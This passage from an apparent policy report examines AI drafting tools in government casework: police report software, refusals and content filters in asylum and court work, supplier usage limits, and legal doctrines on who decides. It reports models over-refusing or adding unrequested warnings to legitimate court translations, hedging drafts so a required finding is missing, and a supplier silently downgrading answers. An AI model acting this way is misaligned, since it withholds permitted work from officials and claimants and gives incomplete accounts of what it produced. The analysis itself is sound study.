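|---|---|---|
| Serve a notice | 40 | 2 |
| Give informal advice | 5 | 15 |
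| Do nothing | 0 | 10 |

An inspector who finds 30 minor breaches a month would once have needed 20 hours to serve a notice for each, and no time to ignore them. With the tool, serving all the notices takes one hour and ignoring all the breaches takes five. Her legal powers are the same, but serving a notice is now the quickest option. Unlike in the Dutch speed camera case, the law still allows her to give a warning, and only the paperwork discourages it.

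The agency may also mistake more enforcement for more lawbreaking. If its inspectors previously found 100 breaches and served 20 notices, the other 80 breaches probably went unrecorded. When the tool raises the number of notices to 60, managers could conclude that lawbreaking has tripled.

It is reasonable to require reasons for leniency, because unrecorded leniency can hide favoritism and a neighbor who complained about the fan deserves to know why the inspector took no action. The problem is that the tool requires a reason only when the inspector is lenient. It could have her choose a response before it drafts anything, and then draft a short no-action note as readily as a notice.

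Draft One, software that Axon sells for drafting police reports from body-camera recordings, provides a real example of this imbalance. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* opens with a sample report about a driver who was speeding in a school zone and got a verbal warning. The draft includes a prompt for the officer to insert a "justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation." A draft can therefore make an officer defend an ordinary act of leniency, though a single sample does not show how the software treats citations. The answers could also be useful, since a department could compare the reasons its officers give for letting different drivers off.

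### From body camera to police report

Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Axon, describe how Draft One works in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*. The process begins when the camera footage reaches Axon's evidence storage. The officer enters the type of incident and the seriousness of the charge. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, following Axon's standing instructions. Where the transcript lacks something the report needs, the model leaves a placeholder. The officer must edit every placeholder and sign with their full name before submitting the report.

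Kulkarni and colleagues say that the model never uses the officer's entries about the incident and the charge, so that the draft reflects only the recorded evidence. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested the product independently and, in *No Man's Hand*, describe a draft based on both the transcript and those entries. If the model does use those entries, an officer's choice of "felony" could lead it to write a narrative that fits a felony.

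The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, points out that the software processes only the recorded speech, not the video. If a man silently raises his hands, the draft will omit it unless somebody mentions it. Officers can fill some of these gaps by talking. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, officers were trained to describe their actions aloud and to record a spoken summary. The narrative then depends partly on what an officer chose to say.

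If an officer sees an open beer can and says "I'll let the beer go", the remark may end up in the draft. Ignoring the can silently leaves nothing in the transcript, so officers could learn to keep quiet about the breaches they overlook.

The placeholders are supposed to make officers read the draft. According to Adams and colleagues, Axon also offers safeguards that insert deliberate errors for officers to find and require officers to write a minimum amount of text themselves. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) reported that departments don't always keep such protections. Even with the safeguards on, an officer can fill in every placeholder and still accept the framing of the rest of the draft.

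Other officials then use the police report to make their own decisions. Ferguson (2025) notes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it influences findings of probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains. A prosecutor deciding whether to drop a minor charge may therefore rely on an account first drafted by a language model.

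### Does it save time?

Police departments and Axon's customers have reported large time savings. Users told Kulkarni and colleagues that the system saved about 22 minutes a report, or 42 percent of the usual time. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Comparisons like this can mislead if officers use the tool mainly for simple incidents.

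To avoid that problem, Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports and found that the tool made no significant difference. They also found no significant difference in a wider analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year.

The trial took place in one department in 2024, with officers who were new to a tool built on GPT-4. It was planned to include enough reports to detect a saving of ten minutes on an average of about 55, so it could have missed a saving of two or three. It is still strong evidence against Axon's advertised claim that officers spent 82 percent less time writing.

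The time spent reviewing drafts probably explains part of the gap between the claims and the trial. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months because, EFF reports, checking the drafts cut into the time saved. A different tool did worse in England. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* describes a pilot at Hertfordshire Constabulary in which a model turned video interviews with victims of domestic abuse into witness statements. The statements were harder to read than officers' own, and some contained fabrications. The process took 18.5 minutes longer per incident, according to a summary of the research quoted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

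### Does it write better reports?

Axon and independent researchers each ran a blind comparison of report quality and reached different conclusions. Axon recruited 24 experts to rate 59 reports written with Draft One and 59 written without it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the same study as a comparison of 113 pairs of reports, but Axon's fuller account shows that there were only 59 reports of each kind, most rated twice.

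| Quality | Officer alone | With Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

Only the differences in terminology and coherence were statistically significant. Axon chose the reports from agencies that share data with it and did not randomly assign officers to use the tool, so better officers or easier incidents could explain some of the difference.

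Axon also counted "very active" words for suspects' behavior, such as "run" rather than "walk." The score for these words fell from 1.9 in officers' own reports to 0.76 in those written with the tool. Axon suggests that calmer wording may better support the presumption of innocence. That is fair if officers tend to exaggerate, but calmer wording is also a framing, and a report should not imply that a suspect who ran had walked. The count can't show which version was closer to the video.

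In the independent study, Adams and his co-authors asked 92 police supervisors to assess 80 reports from a randomized trial. The supervisors had approved reports for 22 years on average, but they could not tell which ones involved AI. They rated the reports that involved AI lower for accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Ratings of overall quality did not reliably differ.

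Both studies tested several qualities at once, which raises the chance that at least one will differ by luck. The independent study's result for accuracy has a *p*-value of 0.038, and Axon's results for terminology and coherence have *p*-values of 0.033 and 0.019. None would meet the 0.01 threshold required by a strict correction for five comparisons. In addition, the supervisors rated how accurate a report seemed rather than checking it against the footage.

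The approval rates are more relevant to discretion. Supervisors judged the AI-assisted reports less complete, as expected when the software works only from speech, but approved about 22 percent of reports in each group. Although the supervisors were strict, they did not filter out the gaps that the tool created.

None of these studies measured whether officers who used the tool gave fewer warnings or filed more serious charges. A department could find out by randomly assigning the tool, as Manchester did, and comparing how the two groups' traffic stops ended. It would need to count the stops from camera or dispatch records, because a stop that ends in an informal warning may never produce a report.

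### A footnote about ChatGPT

Officers who use a public chatbot have none of Axon's placeholders or checks. An example appears in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025), a federal lawsuit over immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists in Chicago. Judge Sara Ellis found many conflicts between agents' reports and their body-camera footage. In a footnote, she added that the footage showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report narrative from several images and a brief sentence about an encounter.

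The judge wrote that, to the extent agents produce force reports this way, it "further undermines their credibility and may explain the inaccuracy of these reports." The judge identified "at least one instance" and did not find that ChatGPT had caused any particular error, though news coverage could easily make the remark sound like a finding about agents in general.

Her broader findings also carry much less weight now. In March 2026 the appeals court vacated her injunction in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026), calling its factual and legal foundations "up for debate." The court cited as an example her finding that no government witness was credible. Because the plaintiffs had dropped the case, the court never decided whether that finding was wrong.

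The incident still illustrates a serious risk that a supervisor will read a plausible justification for force that the agent never had in mind. The Department of Homeland Security's policy allows force only when "no reasonably effective, safe, and feasible alternative" appears to exist, so a force report should explain why the agent did not wait, step back or give another warning. A model given one sentence and a few pictures has no information about what the agent considered, and any reason it supplied for ruling out those alternatives would be a guess.

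### Cases that run out of time

A breach can also go unpunished because nobody finishes the case in time. Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, has nine months to complete a case after it notifies a company of the charges, with one possible extension of up to three months. If it misses the deadline, it must close the case, and the company escapes a penalty even though no official decided to be lenient.

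Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested two ways of getting through OEFA's backlog. Their experiment used an optimization program, not a language model, to divide cases among the legal analysts who draft charges, reports and sanctions. It is relevant because it measured what happened when software took over a discretionary choice inside an enforcement agency.

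The study covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts in the second half of 2023. Some analysts received their cases from managers, as usual, and others received a list from the program. Separately, the researchers added suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases, and the analysts were free to ignore the dates.

Overall, analysts finished about 40 percent of cases by the end of the year. Analysts with the program's lists were 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case by then, while suggested dates raised the chance of finishing on time by about 4 points. Both estimates are uncertain, because they are significant only at the 10 percent level and only after adjusting for differences between cases and analysts. The end of the year was the agency's target rather than the legal deadline, so a late case had not necessarily lapsed.

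The program seems to have done worse because it estimated how long each case would take from the complexity of the case, but not from the skill of the analyst. Suppose a complex case takes a veteran 10 days and a newcomer 25, while a simple one takes them 5 and 6. With 20 days left and one case of each kind, the agency finishes both if the veteran gets the complex case, but only the simple one if the newcomer does. Managers tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, but the program mostly did not. Complex cases accounted for most of the drop in completions.

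The comparison may overstate how well the managers do, because they had fewer analysts than usual to assign and could give each one more thought. The researchers found no difference in fines or appeals, but they could compare fines only in cases that had ended in a sanction.

The suggested dates worked mainly for analysts whose cases came from managers. For them, a case with a date was about 5 percentage points more likely to be finished on time than one without, while the program's analysts showed almost no difference. Part of the gain may have come from analysts moving dated cases ahead of undated ones. If so, these optional dates helped determine which companies faced a penalty that year and which were still waiting.

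## Refusals, blocked content and hedged drafts

A drafting tool can also hold up a case by producing no draft. Developers train language models to decline requests that could help someone do harm, but officials routinely handle files about violence, sexual abuse and drugs. A model may refuse an official's legitimate request because it resembles a dangerous one, or answer it so cautiously that the draft is little use.

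Suppose an asylum claimant tells her interviewer that police arrested her at a protest, beat her feet with a cable and raped her in a cell. She adds that she has used heroin to sleep ever since. The officer asks a tool to summarize the interview and draft a decision.

### Four ways to lose part of a file

The model itself may refuse. Its training may lead it to treat a claimant's account of rape as a request for violent sexual material. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies refusals and reports 144 in which GPT-4o gave no reason, 72 percent of them identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to give reasons.

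A cloud provider's content filter is separate software that checks both the text sent to the model and the text it produces. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office's interview summarizer runs on Microsoft's AI platform, Azure. Microsoft applies default filters to all the OpenAI models on Azure except Whisper, which transcribes speech. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* explains that the filters grade text as safe, low, medium or high for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and by default block anything medium or high. The definitions reposted by kurtsh (2025) include assault and forced acts in the sexual category.

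The claimant's account could therefore trigger the filter in two of its four categories. It should still pass, because Microsoft classes sensitive terms in professional contexts as safe, but a filter can misclassify the context. The Home Office may have changed the default settings. There is no published evidence that a filter has blocked an asylum interview.

The agency's own system prompt can have a similar effect. An instruction to leave out graphic detail protects the claimant's privacy, but it could also lead the model to replace "raped" with "mistreated." The officer may not know about the instruction.

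In a soft refusal, the model answers but states the facts vaguely or doesn't reach a conclusion. Human raters for *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) were told to count a response as a refusal if it looked helpful but left out the core of what the user had asked for. A draft decision might describe the claimant's arrest and call her account "deeply concerning" but never state whether she would be in danger if she returned.

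| Cause | What the officer sees | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | An apology or an explanation | The developer, or the agency by choosing another model |
| Content filter | An error message or a gap | The cloud provider, and the agency within the provider's limits |
| Rule in the system prompt | A draft that omits or softens something | The agency or its vendor |
| Soft refusal | A draft that looks complete | The developer, or the agency by testing and changing its instructions |

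When a request fails, an agency can easily blame the content filter for a refusal that came from the model. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) complained that Azure had refused harmless requests about booking medical appointments, even with the violence and self-harm filters at their least strict setting. The reply was "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request," which is almost exactly GPT-4o's stock refusal. When Azure blocked a prompt in an example from *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), it instead returned an error code that named its content policy. Mujtaba's requests may therefore have been refused by the model itself, in which case no filter setting would have helped.

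Filters can also change without warning. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), another customer reported that inputs once blocked as "high" severity were passing as "low," though the customer had not changed any settings. Both reports are single complaints on a support forum, but an agency could guard against both problems by logging the cause of each failure and rerunning the same test files every month.

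### How often models refuse

The best evidence from inside a public body comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose staff use models on the court's own computers to translate and summarize documents. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, report that refusals and unrequested warnings routinely interrupt this work in criminal cases. They turned 100 of the most disturbing passages from the court's published rulings into 5,200 requests in four languages, and sent each request three times to five models similar to the court's own.

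| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with a warning | Translations with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma 4 almost never refused to translate, but it added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations. An agency that counted only refusals would miss these warnings. Some of them also comment on the evidence. One response described a passage as "a horrific act of sexual abuse," which, in an undecided case, would treat an allegation as proven.

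The target language also affected refusals, with Llama refusing 13.6 percent of translations into French but only 1.9 percent of those into German. Chance accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results, so an officer whose request fails may succeed by sending it again.

Telling the model who is asking has mixed effects. In a smaller test by Wuhrmann and colleagues, a one-sentence system prompt identifying the court halved Llama's refusals. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with smaller models in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They gave four models 1,652 paragraphs from the same court's criminal judgments, with and without an opening statement that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court. The statement raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals from 18.8 to 69.0 percent in English and from 12.5 to 23.4 percent in French. Gemma 4 and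 Qwen3 refused less than 1 percent of the paragraphs either way.

The two studies used different models and put the statement in different places, so neither result refutes the other. An agency would have to test its own wording on its own model. Wuhrmann and colleagues also eliminated Llama's refusals by altering the model itself, but the altered model complied with harmful requests much more often.

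An agency can run all of these models on its own machines. The big commercial models now seldom refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of prompts from public test sets to six of them in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered nearly all the harmless questions in the classic tests of over-refusal. But those tests use isolated prompts, so they don't measure how the models handle long documents such as a 50-page interview about torture.

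Commercial models have also refused requests from government staff. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic, Claude's developer, then worked with the government to make the model suitable for the CDC's work. Nobody appears to have published a similar case from a benefits or permitting agency, so it is plausible that refusals affect those agencies' decisions, but there is no direct evidence.

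### What happens to the claim

An officer will at least notice an outright refusal. Without a summary, the officer has to read the transcript, and may understand the claimant better as a result. But reading it takes time, and an officer with targets to meet has a reason to leave until last any file that the tool won't process.

Small refusal rates add up in long files, just as small omission rates do. If a file contains ten disturbing passages and a tool processes each separately, with an independent 7 percent chance of refusal, it will refuse at least one passage in about half of such files. A claimant whose file contains no such passages does not face this risk.

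A tool's overall failure rate can hide which claimants face delays. If 200 of 1,000 claimants describe torture or sexual violence, and the tool fails on 30 percent of their files but on nobody else's, it fails on 60 files, or only 6 percent of the total. An agency would see this pattern only if it counted failures separately for each kind of claim.

A sanitized summary causes a different kind of harm, because the officer has no reason to suspect it. If a claimant says police raped her and the summary reads "mistreated", an officer who relies on it may underestimate what she would face on return. If she later describes the rape to somebody who has read only the summary, they may think she has changed her story. According to an essay published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, people express trauma in fragmented and ambiguous ways, and a polished summary can flatten such testimony.

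Research interviews provide some evidence that safety training can erase people's accounts. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small Llama models to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. They concluded that the models' guardrails caused "substantial narrative erasure." Both models date from 2024, and the smaller has a billion parameters, so current models would probably do better. But people who have lived with violence have more to lose from this fault than others do.

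A hedged draft can omit the one finding that the law requires. The officer has to decide whether the claimant would be in danger, and a draft that calls the evidence "difficult to assess" does not answer that question. Such a draft also works against a claimant who has to prove her case, because an officer who signs it will probably reject her claim. The packer could lose in the same way if the draft decision in her case said it was "unclear" whether she had asked for day work.

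Current models often avoid adverse judgments about real institutions. Jordan asked nine of them to name, as a matter of opinion, one institution of a given type that fitted an allegation. The share of clear answers ranged from 4 percent (Claude Opus 4.8) to 59 percent (GPT-5.6 Sol). Jordan chose questions that Opus 5 sometimes refused and gave the models no evidence, so caution was often the right response. A test for casework would give the model a full case file and the legal standard, then count how often its draft reaches a finding.

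It can be useful for a model not to reach a conclusion if the draft leaves a visible blank for the officer to fill in, but a vague paragraph hides that the conclusion is missing.

Suppliers can also give a weaker answer without telling the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. After complaints, the company apologized and promised to show users every such switch. The requests were unrelated to casework, but an agency could require the same notice in its contract.

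### Supplier rules and public powers

Suppliers also use contract terms, called usage policies, to limit what customers may do with a model. A usage policy can forbid tasks that the model would not refuse. Anthropic's policy for US military work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that this limit was purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and could not directly see how the military used the model.

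In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Defense secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors would never have "veto power" over the department. He had already issued a memo requiring an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

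On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labeled the company a risk to the military supply chain. The order also affected civilian staff whose work had nothing to do with weapons. A Food and Drug Administration employee told NOTUS that "there is no substitute" for Claude in study reviews and regulatory writing.

The courts have since reached different results under different laws. On August 27 the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate risk designation, two to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government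 users requested. On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which Morse expected the full court to grant (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Refusing an unlawful instruction

The Pentagon dispute concerned uses that the government considered lawful. A harder question is whether a model should refuse when an official asks for something unlawful, such as a decision stating that a claimant missed an interview she attended.

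Civil services have long relied on officials who object. In Germany, a federal official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell their superior and, if the superior insists, the next superior up. If the second superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out, unless it violates human dignity or the official can see that obeying would be an offense. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have proposed something similar for machines. Their "law-following AI" would refuse to break the law even when a government instructs it to.

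The case for such refusals grows stronger as drafting tools replace staff. Suppose an agency head wants to deny 5,000 claims on a ground that a court has already rejected. If 50 officers have to write the decisions, any of them might object or alert a lawyer. Far fewer people could object if a model drafts the decisions and three officers sign them all, and a model that refused to draft them would make up for some of that lost resistance.

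Critics answer that a private company would then be limiting public powers without having been elected or appointed. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in the Anthropic dispute that military authority belongs to the government, "not a tech company," according to MeriTalk. A benefits agency could make the same complaint if a supplier considered its enforcement "abusive" and stopped it from collecting debts that the legislature had told it to collect. Models also misjudge requests, as the Swiss results show, and if one supplier misreads the law, work could stop in every office that uses its model.

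The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A government that demands "all lawful uses" has not asked for help with unlawful ones, so a model could meet that demand and still refuse to invent a missed interview. The harder question is who decides whether a use is lawful when that is in doubt. A model has only the file and its instructions, so it may rely on a ruling that a higher court has overturned.

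Falsifying a fact or backdating a notice is wrong on almost any reading of the law, so a tool that refuses to do either takes little from an agency's legitimate powers. For disputed points of law, following the German procedure would be better than refusing. The tool could write the draft, attach an objection and send both to a supervisor, who would have to answer in writing before anyone signed. An elected government would keep its power to decide, but a named person would have to take responsibility for the answer.

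## Who made the decision in law

An official who signs a decision has not necessarily made it in law. Legislatures give powers to particular people, such as a minister or a case officer, and courts can set a decision aside if someone else made it in substance. Judges developed these rules with subordinates, superiors and rigid policies in mind. No court appears to have ruled on whether an official who signs a language model's draft has made the decision it contains.

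### Delegation, dictation and fettering

*Unlawful delegation* occurs when the person who holds a power lets someone who lacks it decide. Suppose the law gives a case officer the power to decide the packer's penalty, but the agency has the tool send out decisions overnight under the officer's printed name. That is unlawful delegation unless another law lets software decide.

*Acting under dictation* means that the authorised official makes the decision but obeys someone who has no right to control it. For example, the officer reads the packer's file and thinks two weeks is fair, but imposes eight because the software vendor insists that staff accept the tool's figure.

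*Fettering* means deciding in advance how a discretion will be used, so that nobody considers the individual case. For example, the agency decides that everyone who resigns over a change of shift will lose eight weeks, and the officer refuses to hear why the packer should lose fewer.

An agency can answer these charges by showing that an authorized officer made the decision, was free to disagree with the draft, and would have considered an exception. An officer who may edit the draft seems to meet all three conditions, which is why the old rules are poorly suited to drafting tools.

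### Who may act for a minister

British law has never required ministers to personally make every decision that statutes assign to them. In *Carltona* (1943), a factory owner objected that a civil servant had requisitioned the factory under a power that belonged to the Commissioners of Works. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) quotes Lord Greene's reply that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them." Officials may therefore use a minister's powers, and the minister answers for what they do.

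*Adams* shows the limits of this principle. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. The legislation allowed detention where it appeared "to the Secretary of State" that a person was suspected of involvement in terrorism. Adams twice tried to escape and was convicted both times. Decades later, the Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary of State had to consider each case personally, so the detention was unlawful and the convictions could not stand. The court's provisional view was that, to decide whether a minister must act personally, judges should look at the structure and wording of the legislation and the gravity of the consequences. Personal consideration was evidently possible, since a later Secretary of State had considered every such order himself.

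Under *Carltona*, a civil servant can refuse asylum in a minister's name. The principle is much harder to extend to a model deciding alone, because Lord Greene's judgment referred to "responsible officials of the department." An agency that wants software to decide would be safer with legislation, such as the Australian law that lets computer programs make some decisions about business names.

When an officer signs, though, the agency does not need to extend any legal principle, because the officer holds the power and the agency can describe the model as a writing aid. *Carltona* identifies who may decide but sets no minimum for how much of the thinking that person must do. A legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools took the view that the tools, as its authors understood them, neither delegate nor fetter the decision.

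### How firm a policy may be

In the leading British case on fettering discretion, British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The government could give grants toward new industrial equipment, but it refused them for any item costing less than £25. The company complained that a fixed threshold left no room for discretion.

In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords rejected that argument. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority dealing with many similar applications will develop a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule." He had no objection to this, provided the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say." Officials had carefully considered the company's arguments, so they could keep to the £25 limit.

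A benefits agency could therefore adopt eight weeks as its starting point for resignations over a change of shift, and put that in the system prompt. It would risk fettering its discretion if the software accepted no other number, or if managers told officers never to change it.

The rule against rigid policies is much less useful against a language model's default. Nobody has adopted the default as policy, so a court may have no policy to call rigid. If the default varies between runs, it has not even bound the officer to one answer. The packer can therefore lose extra weeks without anyone having closed their mind to her case.

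Lord Reid's condition also assumes that the new information reaches the person who is willing to listen. If the packer names the colleague who heard her ask for day work, but the summary omits the colleague, the officer has not refused to listen. The packer would do better to argue that the officer overlooked relevant evidence, which is a separate ground of challenge.

### What the official has to read

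American law comes closer to a rule on what an official must read before signing. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), agents who bought and sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. The law required a "full hearing" first, and the agents alleged that the Secretary had considered neither the evidence nor the arguments. The Supreme Court ruled that his order would be invalid if an assistant had considered them in his place. Subordinates could sift and analyze the evidence, but the person who decided had to "consider and appraise" it.

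The case went back for a trial, where the Secretary described what he had done. The record held about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, and he had read parts of it to get the general idea. Officials from the bureau that had presented the government's side had drafted 180 findings for him. He read the agents' written arguments and a transcript of the oral argument, discussed the findings with the officials, changed a few of the fees and signed. He testified that the result was his "own independent reactions to the findings."

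The US Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938) set the order aside because the agents first saw the findings when the order arrived, so they had no chance to answer them. The Court assumed that the Secretary understood the evidence well enough. A month later, when it refused to rehear the case, the Court gave a stricter account, saying that the Secretary had not made the findings "upon his own consideration of the evidence."

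If the only problem was that the findings were secret, an agency that uses a drafting tool could solve it by showing claimants the draft before anyone signs. But if the Secretary also had to weigh the evidence himself, a decision by an officer who read nothing else is open to challenge even when the claimant has seen the draft.

The agents' lawyers had proposed a more precise test, under which subordinates would present both sides fairly and leave the choice to the Secretary where the evidence supported more than one conclusion. The Court did not adopt this as a rule, but it would be a good rule for a drafting tool. The tool would set the packer's account beside her employer's and let the officer decide whom to believe, instead of settling the question by stating that she never asked for day work.

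Congress also passed a law in 1940 that let the overloaded Secretary of Agriculture delegate regulatory functions. The department used it to create the post of Judicial Officer (Flavin, 1958, *The Functions of the Judicial Officer, United States Department of Agriculture*). The *Morgan* rule comes from a statute that promised a full hearing, so it may not help a claimant whose case an officer lawfully decides on paper.

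### A letter that was not a decision

An Australian tax case is the leading authority on officials who send out computer-generated text without reading it. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. After talking to both men, an officer typed details into a template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter offered to accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time, but the tax office told him he still owed most of the interest. In 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of the interest.

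In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich argued that the tax office had used up its discretion by sending the letter and so had no power to decide again, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. All three judges thought that the letter, read naturally, offered to clear the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against him, holding that a decision to cancel the interest needed "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had decided to give Pintarich time to pay but had reached no view on the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that the amount exceeded his authority. Campbell's *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal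 that October.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought automation was quickly making the majority's description of a decision outdated. He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practice and whether people outside it would take the letter for a decision. He compared the officer to someone who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it without checking. In his view, an unread draft becomes a decision when the agency sends it, and a court can then review it for legal error.

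The majority's rule protected the agency rather than the citizen. If the packer's officer signed an unread draft that imposed no penalty, the agency could later argue that nobody had decided anything and impose an eight-week penalty, even though the packer might already have spent the money. If the unread draft imposed a thirteen-week penalty, the packer could argue that her claim was still undecided, but only if she found out that the officer had not read the draft.

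The majority called the circumstances "quite unusual" and doubted they would recur often, but Justice Kerr was already skeptical of that prediction in 2018. A court might still distinguish a model's draft from the tax office's template. The officer could not customize the letter's text, according to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required ATO speaks on correspondence error*. Because an officer can edit a model's draft, a judge may be more willing to assume that they meant whatever they left in.

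### Four officers and the same draft

Suppose four officers each receive a draft that gives the packer eight weeks. One signs it without reading it, one reads only the draft, one reads the whole record and keeps the draft, and one rewrites it. The table shows how the rules apply to each officer, assuming the law gives the decision to the officer and requires them to consider the evidence.

| What the officer does | Unlawful delegation | Dictation | Fettering | Mental process under *Pintarich* |
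|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs unread | Strong argument | Only if someone gave an order | Only if the officer treats drafts as binding | Probably missing |
| Reads only the draft | Arguable, especially under *Morgan* | Only if someone gave an order | Only if the officer treats drafts as binding | Probably present |
| Reads the record and keeps the draft | Very weak | Only if the officer disagreed but obeyed | Only if the officer ruled out exceptions | Present |
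| Rewrites the draft | None | Very weak | Only if a rigid policy controls the new text | Present |

The hardest legal question arises when an officer reads only the draft. The officer has considered the draft and reached a conclusion, which probably satisfies *Pintarich*. But the Secretary in *Morgan* at least read the other side's arguments, and this officer may have read nothing written by the person the decision affects. The agency's best argument is that officials have always relied on briefings from subordinates. The best reply is that a subordinate can explain the briefing and answer for its mistakes, whereas a model cannot be held to account.

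None of the doctrines covers the draft's influence on an officer who reads the record and then keeps the draft. Suppose this officer would have imposed four weeks without a draft but kept the eight it suggested. They had the power, considered the evidence, took no orders and could have chosen another figure, so a court would have no reason under these rules to ask where the eight weeks came from. Even an officer who rewrites the draft may have settled on six weeks because the tool suggested eight. The packer then loses two weeks that she would have kept if the officer had worked alone.

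A rule against any decision influenced by a draft would be hard to design, because courts would also have to set aside decisions influenced by a colleague's memo or a lawyer's argument. The doctrines protect the official's authority to choose, and an official can use that authority badly, or under heavy influence, without giving it away.

### Why courts rarely ask what an official was thinking

Even an officer who signs a decision without reading it is fairly safe, because the packer has to prove that the officer didn't read it. Under the presumption of regularity, courts assume that officials did their duty unless evidence suggests otherwise. If the decision states that the officer considered all the evidence, a court will normally accept that statement, even though a language model may have written it for the officer to sign.

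In the stockyard dispute, the US Supreme Court also rejected the obvious way to find out, which is to question the official. Later in the litigation, the agents questioned the Secretary in court about how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary "should never have been subjected to this examination." He reasoned that nobody may question a judge in that way and that the administrative process deserves the same respect.

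Courts also have practical reasons not to question officers about how they decided a case. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the government warned the US Supreme Court about the "novel and dangerous doctrine" of letting parties sue on a mere belief that nobody had considered their case carefully. An agency that decides 50,000 claims a year could not send its officers to court to explain each one. An officer asked about a file a year later may also sincerely remember giving it more thought than they did.

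American courts usually avoid questioning officials about how they reached a decision. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted that judges might do so after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior, or when no formal findings explain the decision. The second exception is less useful to a claimant when officials draft with a language model, because the model can supply formal findings for every decision.

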